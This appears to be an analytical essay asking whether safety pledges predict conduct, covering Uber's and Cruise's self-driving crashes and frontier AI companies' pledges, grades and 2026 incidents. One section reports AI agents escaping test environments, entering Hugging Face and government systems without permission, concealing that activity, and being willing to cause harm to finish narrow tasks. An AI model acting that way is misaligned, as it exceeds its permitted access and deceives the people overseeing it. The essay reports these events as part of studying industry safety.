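Self-driving cars run on AI, and investigators have examined some of their worst failures in enough detail for outsiders to compare what developers said about safety with what they did. In 2018, a test car run by Uber, the ride-hailing company, killed a pedestrian. In 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), seriously injured another. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, also promised safer roads but has reported much better safety results.

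### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Software was driving, and an Uber operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

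The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then at different times as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. By then a collision was unavoidable, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision. The car hit her at 39 mph.

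Uber relied on the operator to make up for these weaknesses. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could have stopped in time.

### What Uber said and what it had removed

Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the company relied on its eight "norms" to guide safety instead. The first was "We do the right thing. Period." and the last was "We make bold bets". None mentioned safety. The division did have specific rules, including a ban on using a hand-held phone while driving, and investigators saw posters about the ban near the drivers' lounge at the Tempe site.

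Uber had also disabled two of the Volvo's safeguards, its collision warning and automatic emergency brake, whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered Volvo's system incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and their braking commands could conflict. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system switched on. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

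The other safeguard was a second operator in the car. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, which let the company put more test cars on the road. The second operator could also spot hazards and, as the NTSB pointed out, reminded the first what the job required.

A second operator and a working Volvo brake could each have compensated for a failure of the first operator, and a rough calculation shows how much they might have mattered. The operator spent 34% of the trip looking at her phone. If the software missed a hazard at a random moment, and an operator always reacted in time unless looking at a phone, a single operator would fail to prevent 34% of such collisions. A brake that avoided 85% of the collisions the operator failed to prevent would reduce that to about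 5%. Adding a second operator who was equally but independently inattentive would reduce it to about 2%. The true figures would differ, since many glances were short and two colleagues might distract each other.

People at Uber knew that pedestrians sometimes cross in the middle of a block. The self-driving division trained its operators to expect this, and operators told the NTSB that they had encountered it on the road. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Yet the software could not predict that a pedestrian might cross mid-block.

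### A licensed and trained operator

The operator held a valid Arizona driving licence with no restrictions. Uber had checked her driving record and given her three weeks of training, with written and driving tests. She had supervised the software for 152 hours and completed the same route 73 times. She had also earned a bonus for the last quarter of 2017 for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. The NTSB concluded that licensing, experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash.

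Her experience may even have made the problem worse. People are poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and they tend to pay less attention the better it works, which researchers call automation complacency. NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg suggested that she felt able to watch her phone partly because of 73 successful trips. A driving test cannot measure this complacency, because it lasts minutes and the candidate does the driving.

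Supervision could have caught the problem. The car had a camera facing the operator, but managers seldom looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked hers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Its disciplinary policy called for dismissal, but the company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. With so few checks, nobody could know how many more operators were breaking the rule. An outsider would have learned more from a random sample of the videos than from the rule, the posters or the training certificates.

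### Safety culture or missing expertise?

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors, all of which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture": poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine.

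The NTSB based its finding of a poor safety culture mostly on evidence about conduct and organisation, such as missing plans, unenforced rules and unwatched videos, rather than on a survey of attitudes. The division had a technical team for system safety but no manager devoted to the safety of its road tests. The head of operations did that job as well, without experience in safety management. The NTSB also counted the lack of people with that background as part of the poor culture.

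Uber lacked a relevant kind of expertise, and whether it hired people who had it depended on what its leaders thought important. The case therefore doesn't simply show that culture predicts safe practice better than credentials do. An outsider could have noticed the missing expertise by asking who was responsible for the safety of road tests and what else that person did.

Uber stopped testing after the crash and commissioned internal and external reviews. When it resumed in December 2018, it drove only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, with two operators in each car. It had solved the radar conflict, so it could leave Volvo's automatic braking system on. New cameras sounded an alert and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up a separate safety department led by people with long experience in the field, and let any employee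 ask for testing to stop.

The NTSB welcomed these changes but said only that they began to address the deficiencies. Uber was still building a safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and controlling risks, and expected to finish it in 2024. In August 2020, Uber promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). That December it agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another self-driving company, so outsiders never saw whether Uber would have kept up the reforms.

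### Cruise's collision and its account to regulators

Cruise had gone further than Uber in its promises and its operations. It began a driverless ride service in San Francisco in 2021 and charged for rides from June 2022. Its stated mission was to make transport cleaner, safer and more accessible. In its annual report for 2022, GM called safety "the gating metric" for Cruise's expansion and said a safety management system supported it. In the same passage, GM said Cruise wanted to deliver its services "as soon as possible".

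On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her too. According to Cruise, its car could not have avoided hitting her, but the software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging the woman, who was trapped underneath.

Cruise's disclosure to regulators was a separate failure. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate it, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities regulator. By the morning after the collision, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. That day, staff briefed the San Francisco mayor's office, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. They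 planned to play a 45-second video of the collision and let it "speak for itself". They did not point out the dragging, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly.

Senior staff were more concerned with press reports that blamed Cruise for the first impact. Shortly after midnight, employees drafted a background statement for reporters which said the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. They may not yet have known this was false. But once Cruise had the full video, it did not correct the public account and kept showing the media a version that left out the dragging. Cruise also had a written procedure for responding to serious incidents, but at least one employee told the lawyers that staff had abandoned it that night because it took too much manual work.

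The lawyers blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead anyone. That conclusion deserves some caution. The lawyers reviewed over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but they interviewed no regulators and could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Welch (2024) noted in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that Cruise paid for the report. Smith (2024) noted in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that GM was also a client and that the report did not cover GM's internal discussions.

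*GM is facing a Justice Department investigation* (Liedtke, 2024) reports that the US Justice Department was already investigating by January 2024. That November, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The admission is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' more lenient view.

The lawyers' report doesn't establish whether Cruise's cars were safe, because the lawyers left that question to engineers. A company can hide a minor fault or disclose a serious one. But regulators depend on developers for much of what they know, so poor candour is a warning about safety even when its direct cause is panic about bad publicity.

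The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Cruise recalled its software, replaced its senior managers and cut its workforce. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved the remaining work into its own driver-assistance development.

### Five million miles and Waymo's record

Cruise had said that the October collision was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. This sounds reassuring, but one event is very little evidence. If injuries occur at random and the expected number over that distance is λ, the chance of seeing at most one is

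e^(−λ)(1 + λ)

which falls to 2.5% when λ is about 5.6. The chance of seeing at least one, 1 − e^(−λ), falls to 2.5% when λ is about 0.025. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate therefore runs from one injury in about 200 million miles to one in 900,000. Cruise could have been far safer than its record suggested or several times more dangerous.

Waymo has published much stronger evidence. In 2025 the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a study by Waymo's researchers of 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. The researchers calculated crashes per mile from Waymo's reports to NHTSA and compared the rates with estimates for human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

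Outsiders have checked some of this. The journal's reviewers examined the method, and NHTSA publishes the crash reports, so other researchers can count them. But Waymo supplies its own mileage, and the human figures depend partly on estimates of how many crashes never reach the police. In another comparison, based on liability claims over 25.3 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have produced. A company has less control over claims than over its own reports, because the injured person decides whether to file a claim.

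We can't tell from these figures whether Waymo's engineers, culture, technology or choice of roads deserves the credit. But the figures do show how little an outsider could learn from stated values. Uber promised to do the right thing, and Cruise and Waymo both promised safer travel. Waymo differed in having a record of injuries over a long distance that others could partly check. A new developer has no such record, so an outsider has to look at its safeguards instead.

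### Would a testing permit have given a warning?

Engineering degrees would probably not have helped an outsider choose between the three companies. All of them employed skilled engineers, so degrees varied too little to be a useful predictor, and the NTSB did not blame the Tempe crash on a lack of engineering qualifications. Experience in safety management looks more useful, since its absence at Uber affected how the division planned and supervised its tests.

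A testing permit is a licence for a company, and its value depends on what the state asks for:

| State | What it required for tests with an operator on board, as the NTSB described it |
|---|---|
| Arizona | No application or permit, before the crash or in the 20 months after it |
| California | A permit, operator training, earlier tests in controlled conditions, and reports of crashes and of each time the software handed over control |
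| Pennsylvania, from July 2018 | A voluntary permit, with plans for operator fatigue and inattention, and either two operators or enhanced training above 25 mph |

Uber's Tempe programme tested cars at up to 45 mph with one operator and few checks on whether the operator was paying attention. Answering the questions Pennsylvania asks permit applicants would have exposed this. Officials there asked each of the first six applicants for more information before granting a permit, which suggests they read the applications. But they wrote the rules after the Tempe crash and told the NTSB that the crash had influenced the rules, so the rules are not evidence that regulators would have spotted the danger in advance.

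Cruise's California permit for driverless cars did not prevent one of its cars from dragging a person. To prevent this, a reviewer would have had to ask what the software would do with a person under the car. The permit was more useful afterwards, because the DMV could take it away, and did so within 22 days. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Uber's crash, even though the state had never required a permit. Discipline after an injury can protect other people, but it gives no warning to someone choosing between developers before the injury happens.

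Reporting rules can also distort behaviour. Critics of California's disengagement reports pointed out that a developer could improve its figures by making the software hand control to the human driver less readily, which might make the tests more dangerous.

### Hindsight in the search for a bad culture

As at Davis-Besse, investigators examined Uber's culture only after a failure, and had no comparison group of developers without one. The share of developers with a given weakness limits how much that weakness can reveal. By Bayes' theorem,

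P(crash | weakness) / P(crash) = P(weakness | crash) / P(weakness)

and since P(weakness | crash) can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1/P(weakness). For example, Uber had not published a safety self-assessment when the crash happened. By the time of the NTSB's report, only 16 developers had sent one to NHTSA, while 62 had permits to test in California. Even if all 16 were among those 62, about 74% of permit holders had not sent one. If the permit holders represent the industry, the lack of an assessment could have raised the estimated risk of a crash by at most 35%. If only one developer in ten had switched off an emergency brake without fully replacing it, that fact could have raised the estimate up to tenfold. Nobody seems to have counted.

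Investigators who already suspect a bad culture may also treat unrelated lapses as signs of it. Uber had never given the operator a drug test, despite its own policy. The NTSB cited this as evidence of an inadequate safety culture, although it found that impairment played no part in the crash. Visual Expert, a website on human error, also argues that the NTSB separated the "probable cause" from the "contributing factors" inconsistently, partly because of common biases in how people reason about causes.

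Kroll and colleagues argue, however, that disasters which look like freak accidents usually involve hazards that people knew about but did not act on. The Tempe crash fits this description better than Cruise's collision. Uber's trainers taught operators about jaywalkers, and managers removed the second operator months before the crash. Both facts would be true even if no one had been killed, so they are less open to hindsight bias than a general judgment of the company's values.

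Researchers could reduce the bias by giving reviewers records from several developers, all dating from before any serious crash, with company names removed. The records would cover staffing, supervision, known software limits and decisions to remove safeguards. If reviewers who did not know the outcomes rated the companies that later had crashes as riskier, a diagnosis of bad culture would have some predictive value.

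## Frontier AI companies: safety pledges and conduct up to 2026

Frontier AI companies have made more specific safety promises than Uber and Cruise, whose promises were general. They have published policies that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards these would require, and in its policy Anthropic also promised to pause. In the summer of 2026, several of these companies' agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions) got into computer systems they had no permission to use. Outsiders can therefore compare several years of promises with what the companies did before and after these incidents.

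### Nine companies graded on safety

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), and chose how to weight each indicator themselves. Each company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

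The table also shows grades for two of the areas. The current harms grade covers safety tests, protections and real incidents, and the information sharing grade covers openness and voluntary commitments.

| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | D+ |
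| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- |

The institute concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation, which made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is a judgement about three companies rather than a statistical result, and part of it concerns lobbying, though a company can oppose a safety law and still test its models carefully.

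However, if the letter grades are converted back into numbers, information sharing and current harms have a correlation of 0.79 across the nine companies, though with so few companies the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. Some of the correlation probably arises because the same panel graded both areas and because the richest companies can afford to do well on both. The information sharing grade also covers some conduct, such as publishing a model's standing instructions. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that pledges predict safety, but it does not fit the idea that companies' commitments are unrelated to their conduct.

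The index partly measures what companies say rather than what they do. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing reward voluntary cooperation, such as signing the European Union's code of practice or completing the institute's own survey. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, these five would make up half of one of the six areas, or about 8% of the overall score. They seem to have little effect on the ranking. Averaging the letter grades for the other five areas gives the same order, except that Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai, which had beaten it by 0.01.

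The institute also campaigns on AI. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Endorsement reflects a company's view of policy, which may have little to do with how carefully its engineers work. At least one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads an advocacy group. These facts don't make the grades wrong, but the grades would be more convincing if graders with different views reached similar ones. The institute acknowledges that it has to take official company reports as truthful, and that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture.

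### Sixteen companies that signed the same commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from these commitments, using evidence from the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Anthropic second with 80.0%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%.

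All sixteen companies had made the same commitments, so signing did not distinguish the company that scored 83% from the one that scored 13%. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was more informative. Its six members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. But the members include the largest developers, which have more staff to write documents and more models covered by the commitments. Researchers studying Responsible Care could test whether signing goes with better conduct, but Wang and colleagues could not, because they scored only companies that had signed.

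Companies did best where they had their own reasons to act. All 16 published what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their safety teams, which required naming the team and documenting that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. The other 14 companies failed that indicator, which is the one that comes closest to measuring formal authority.

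Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. Eleven companies scored zero and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average can't be above 21%, and the 17% figure looks right.

These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that guards its models well but keeps its methods secret scores zero on security, and a company can score full marks for publishing a good procedure that it ignores. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when something else the company did undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The commitments were vague enough that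 the two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the ratings.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The industry's best-known promise is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It set out "AI Safety Levels", each a set of safeguards that a model would need once it could do certain dangerous things, such as help somebody make a biological weapon. The original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models become too capable for the safeguards in place, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

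Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended the exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many people seem to have thought the promise was unconditional.

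Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026, after 29 months. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic also said that government action had been slow and that perhaps no single company could provide the strongest safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, it also argued that less responsible developers could take the lead if it stopped while others carried on.

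Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but replaced the promise with regular reports on the risks of its models, public goals on which it grades itself, and recommendations for the whole industry. In a further revision in April, the company stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

Outsiders disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on a widely read AI newsletter, thezvi reported that many close followers of the company thought it had. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on the day of the change, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that people could easily have got the impression of a binding commitment. Williams and Freund, who had already thought Anthropic was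 unlikely to pause, were at first rather negative but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

Anthropic kept some of the policy's other promises. It introduced the third level of safeguards for relevant models in May 2025, and says the policy led it to build better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons. In its record of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) lists small breaches from the first year, including a set of evaluations that it finished three days late. The company had defined the third level in detail and was able to meet it, but had left the higher levels, which might have forced it to stop, largely undefined. An outsider reading the policy in 2023 could have seen this difference and would have had reason to trust the promise about the third level more.

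A company can break even a precise promise, although a specific figure makes the shortfall easier to notice. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned the following year, complaining that the team was "struggling for compute". OpenAI then closed the team and said it was integrating the members across its research.

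The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

### Agents in other people's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate.

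Australian officials also said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics portal without permission in June, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken far too long to tell the government. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that a security firm, Asymmetric Security, later found that OpenAI agents had concealed their activity after entering government websites.

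In August, OpenAI announced new security rules and said it had paused AI training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It also kept many tasks involving Astra, its most capable model, on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. It later cancelled the release of an updated version, Astra 6.1, which it considered unreliable and which often ignored instructions.

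On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). An outside tester's misconfigured environment had given the models internet access. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, in which the testers had deliberately provided internet access. They found no resulting real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

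Anthropic stopped outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk parts were still waiting for review or better monitoring. Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

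The company blamed both weak operational security and the models themselves, which had reasoned towards convenient conclusions and been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not alerted it to misbehaviour this severe, and it has since added tests for the same behaviour. A company's own safety tests can therefore miss what outsiders most want to know, even at the company with the highest grade in the index.

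Meta said in early August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. The company attributed this to a mistake by an independent testing firm, according to the press report in the Office of Representative Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The Standard names Google's models among those in later incidents but gives no details.

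### What the pause pledge predicted

Anthropic withdrew its 2023 commitment to pause, then paused some of its work less than six months later, so the original promise still partly predicted its conduct. OpenAI, which had also weakened its commitments, paused some of its work too. Both companies had recently said they would support a pause only if their competitors joined in, so on this occasion they showed slightly more restraint than their latest statements implied.

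A simple calculation separates what a pledge adds from what a company would do anyway. Let s be the chance that the pledge is still in force when the danger arrives, k the chance that the company then keeps it, and b the chance that the company would pause without a pledge. The chance of a pause is

sk + (1 − s)b

and the pledge has raised it by s(k − b). Suppose that s is 0.4, k is 0.7 and b is 0.3. The chance of a pause is then 46%, of which the pledge contributes 16 percentage points. Someone who took the pledge at face value would have expected 100%.

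These numbers are only illustrative, but events in 2026 affect two of them. Anthropic withdrew its pledge before reaching the levels that might have required a pause, which is a reason to expect a low s for similar pledges. A company has the strongest incentive to drop a demanding promise just before it has to keep it. Both companies also paused some work without a binding promise, so b is evidently above zero, at least for short and partial pauses. A low s and a b above zero both reduce how much an outsider can learn from a pledge.

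The summer's pauses did not directly test the old promise, though. Anthropic had promised to stop before a model became too dangerous for its safeguards, whereas in 2026 both companies stopped after their agents had already entered other people's systems. The old policy might not have applied anyway, because, as Williams and Freund note, it listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment, not as a formal category of risk. The pauses were also limited to certain kinds of training and testing, so they show little about whether either company would stop developing a whole model for months while competitors caught up.

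The old promise may also have helped bring about the later pauses by getting Anthropic's staff used to the idea that safety could hold up a project. OpenAI's similar response makes this harder to argue. The more obvious explanation is that both companies faced a public scandal and a security problem they did not yet know how to fix.

### Why incident counts mislead

An outsider might think of ranking developers by their number of known incidents. The number of incidents that the public can expect to hear about is

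n × p × d × q

where n is the number of test runs, p is the chance that an agent misbehaves in each one, d is the chance that the company notices and q is the chance that it tells anyone. Only p describes how dangerous the agents are.

Suppose a careful company runs 2,000 tests of its AI agents, with a 0.5% chance of misbehaviour in each. It notices 80% of cases and discloses all of those, so the public hears of eight on average. A careless company runs 200 tests with a 2% chance of misbehaviour in each, notices a quarter of cases and discloses half of those, so the public hears of 0.5 on average. Judged by disclosed cases, the careful company looks 16 times worse, although its agents misbehave a quarter as often. Hospitals have the same problem when staff who trust their managers report more mistakes.

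The four companies with the highest scores in the index are the same four whose agents later featured in reports of incidents. The institute stopped collecting evidence before the summer's disclosures, so those disclosures could not have affected its grades. If incidents were unrelated to scores, the chance of this match would be 1 in 126. The match probably arose because the leading companies have more capable agents, test them more and disclose more of what they find, not because safer practice causes more break-ins.

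Testing can even create the opportunity for an incident. Anthropic began its security evaluations in February 2025 with 40 challenges and has since added more, some with outside partners. The institute gives companies credit for using outside testers, but the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed occurred in an outside tester's environment. A company that never invited outsiders to test its models could not have had these incidents, but it would also have learned less about its models.

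Incidents that outsiders discover are a better basis for comparison, because the company has less control over whether they become public. How long a company takes to inform the victim is also a useful measure, and Australia's complaint counts against OpenAI here. Both measures still favour developers whose agents nobody monitors closely.

### What employees have said

Employees can report much that companies do not publish, if it is safe for them to speak. According to the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026. Its reviewers thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not treat staff in line with their own policies. They were most critical of Meta, because it had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company.

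Dismissals of safety researchers are hard to judge from outside. OpenAI dismissed three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. In a post on X, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

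According to a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models. When its security staff examined their phones, they found that some of the three had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear.

The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that managers told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property. All three had been pushing OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor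 what its models are thinking, and Korbak believes he was fired for this.

Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a serious concern, and a company can enforce it more strictly against its critics. It would help to know whether other staff who shared similar information kept their jobs, and whether anyone independent had seen the evidence. Jasmine Wang warned that colleagues would now expect the same treatment if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups. If she is right, OpenAI will hear about fewer problems from its own staff.

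OpenAI has since said it ran a trial in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had removed some of the findings it could share. Anthropic has promised METR's staff access similar to an employee's, but not to certain information, such as the design of its models.

Anthropic also has critics. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in September and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". In November, he joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff.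 An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre of its systems.

People who resign in protest are a tiny, self-selected share of several thousand employees, but they give up more by speaking out than a company does by making a pledge. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up shares in the company to be free to criticise it. Leike warned the same year that safety culture at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", two years before the break-in at Hugging Face. But Anthropic, which had a better reputation for safety, had incidents in the same summer as the break-in, so an outsider could not have predicted from his warning which company would have them.

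Specific testimony about a company deserves more weight than a general verdict on its values, because the company can refute the testimony if it is wrong. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, made a specific claim about who works there.

### Who does the safety work

Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, overseeing them for 12 major launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that the company mostly fixed problems after they appeared and should rely more on experts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power (summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, 2026). thezvi quotes him as saying that in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe.

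OpenAI could answer Robinson's criticism by naming a few such people. Instead, Joshua Achiam, who works there, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct", though he was not replying officially. Robinson presents the problem as cultural, but it also concerns qualifications. If he is right, OpenAI resembles Uber's self-driving division, which had skilled engineers but nobody experienced in safety management running its road tests.

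The only published estimate of safety staff numbers comes from a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had declined to provide figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business research firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety, including 119 at Anthropic, out of more than 11,000 employees (about 3.4%).

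OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said that the estimate was too low but again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. This is plausible, since an engineer who builds security systems may not have "safety" in their job title. If Glass.ai missed two thirds of the safety staff, the true share would be about 10%. It may also have overcounted, because it included temporary fellows and people in schemes that reward outsiders for finding faults.

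Nobody knows what share of safety researchers would be enough. A company could have many whom its managers ignore, or a small team that can stop a release. The estimate would be more useful if companies agreed on who counts as a safety researcher and published comparable figures every year.

There is even less information about qualifications. Advanced degrees are common among researchers at these companies, and no licence for AI engineers exists. Nobody seems to have published a count of degrees, certificates or safety training at each company, so it isn't possible to test whether any of these predicted the companies' conduct in 2026 better than their pledges did. Even with such a count, a difference of ten percentage points in the share of staff with doctorates would probably reflect how much research each company does. The number of staff who had managed safety in a dangerous industry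 looks more relevant, and by Robinson's account that number would be close to zero at OpenAI.

Formal authority varies between companies, and their published policies give some evidence of this. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Its reviewers found that Meta's policy gave the board no power over release decisions, and that xAI's did not identify anyone with the authority to decide. Anthropic has an officer who oversees compliance with its scaling policy. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

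These powers exist on paper, as did those of Boeing's delegated engineers. It would be more informative to know how often someone has used these powers against the wishes of the people running a project. An outsider can't tell from the news that OpenAI cancelled Astra 6.1 whether safety staff blocked the release or executives decided for themselves that the model was not good enough to sell.

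## How to measure both at an AI company

Researchers could test credentials and safety culture against each other at AI companies, but they would need records that the companies now keep private. A workable study would score both at the start of a year and then record safe practice over the next 12 months, so that those later events could not affect the scores. The researchers should also collect each company's safety record for the previous year, to see whether credentials or culture improve predictions based on that record alone.

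### Choosing the outcomes first

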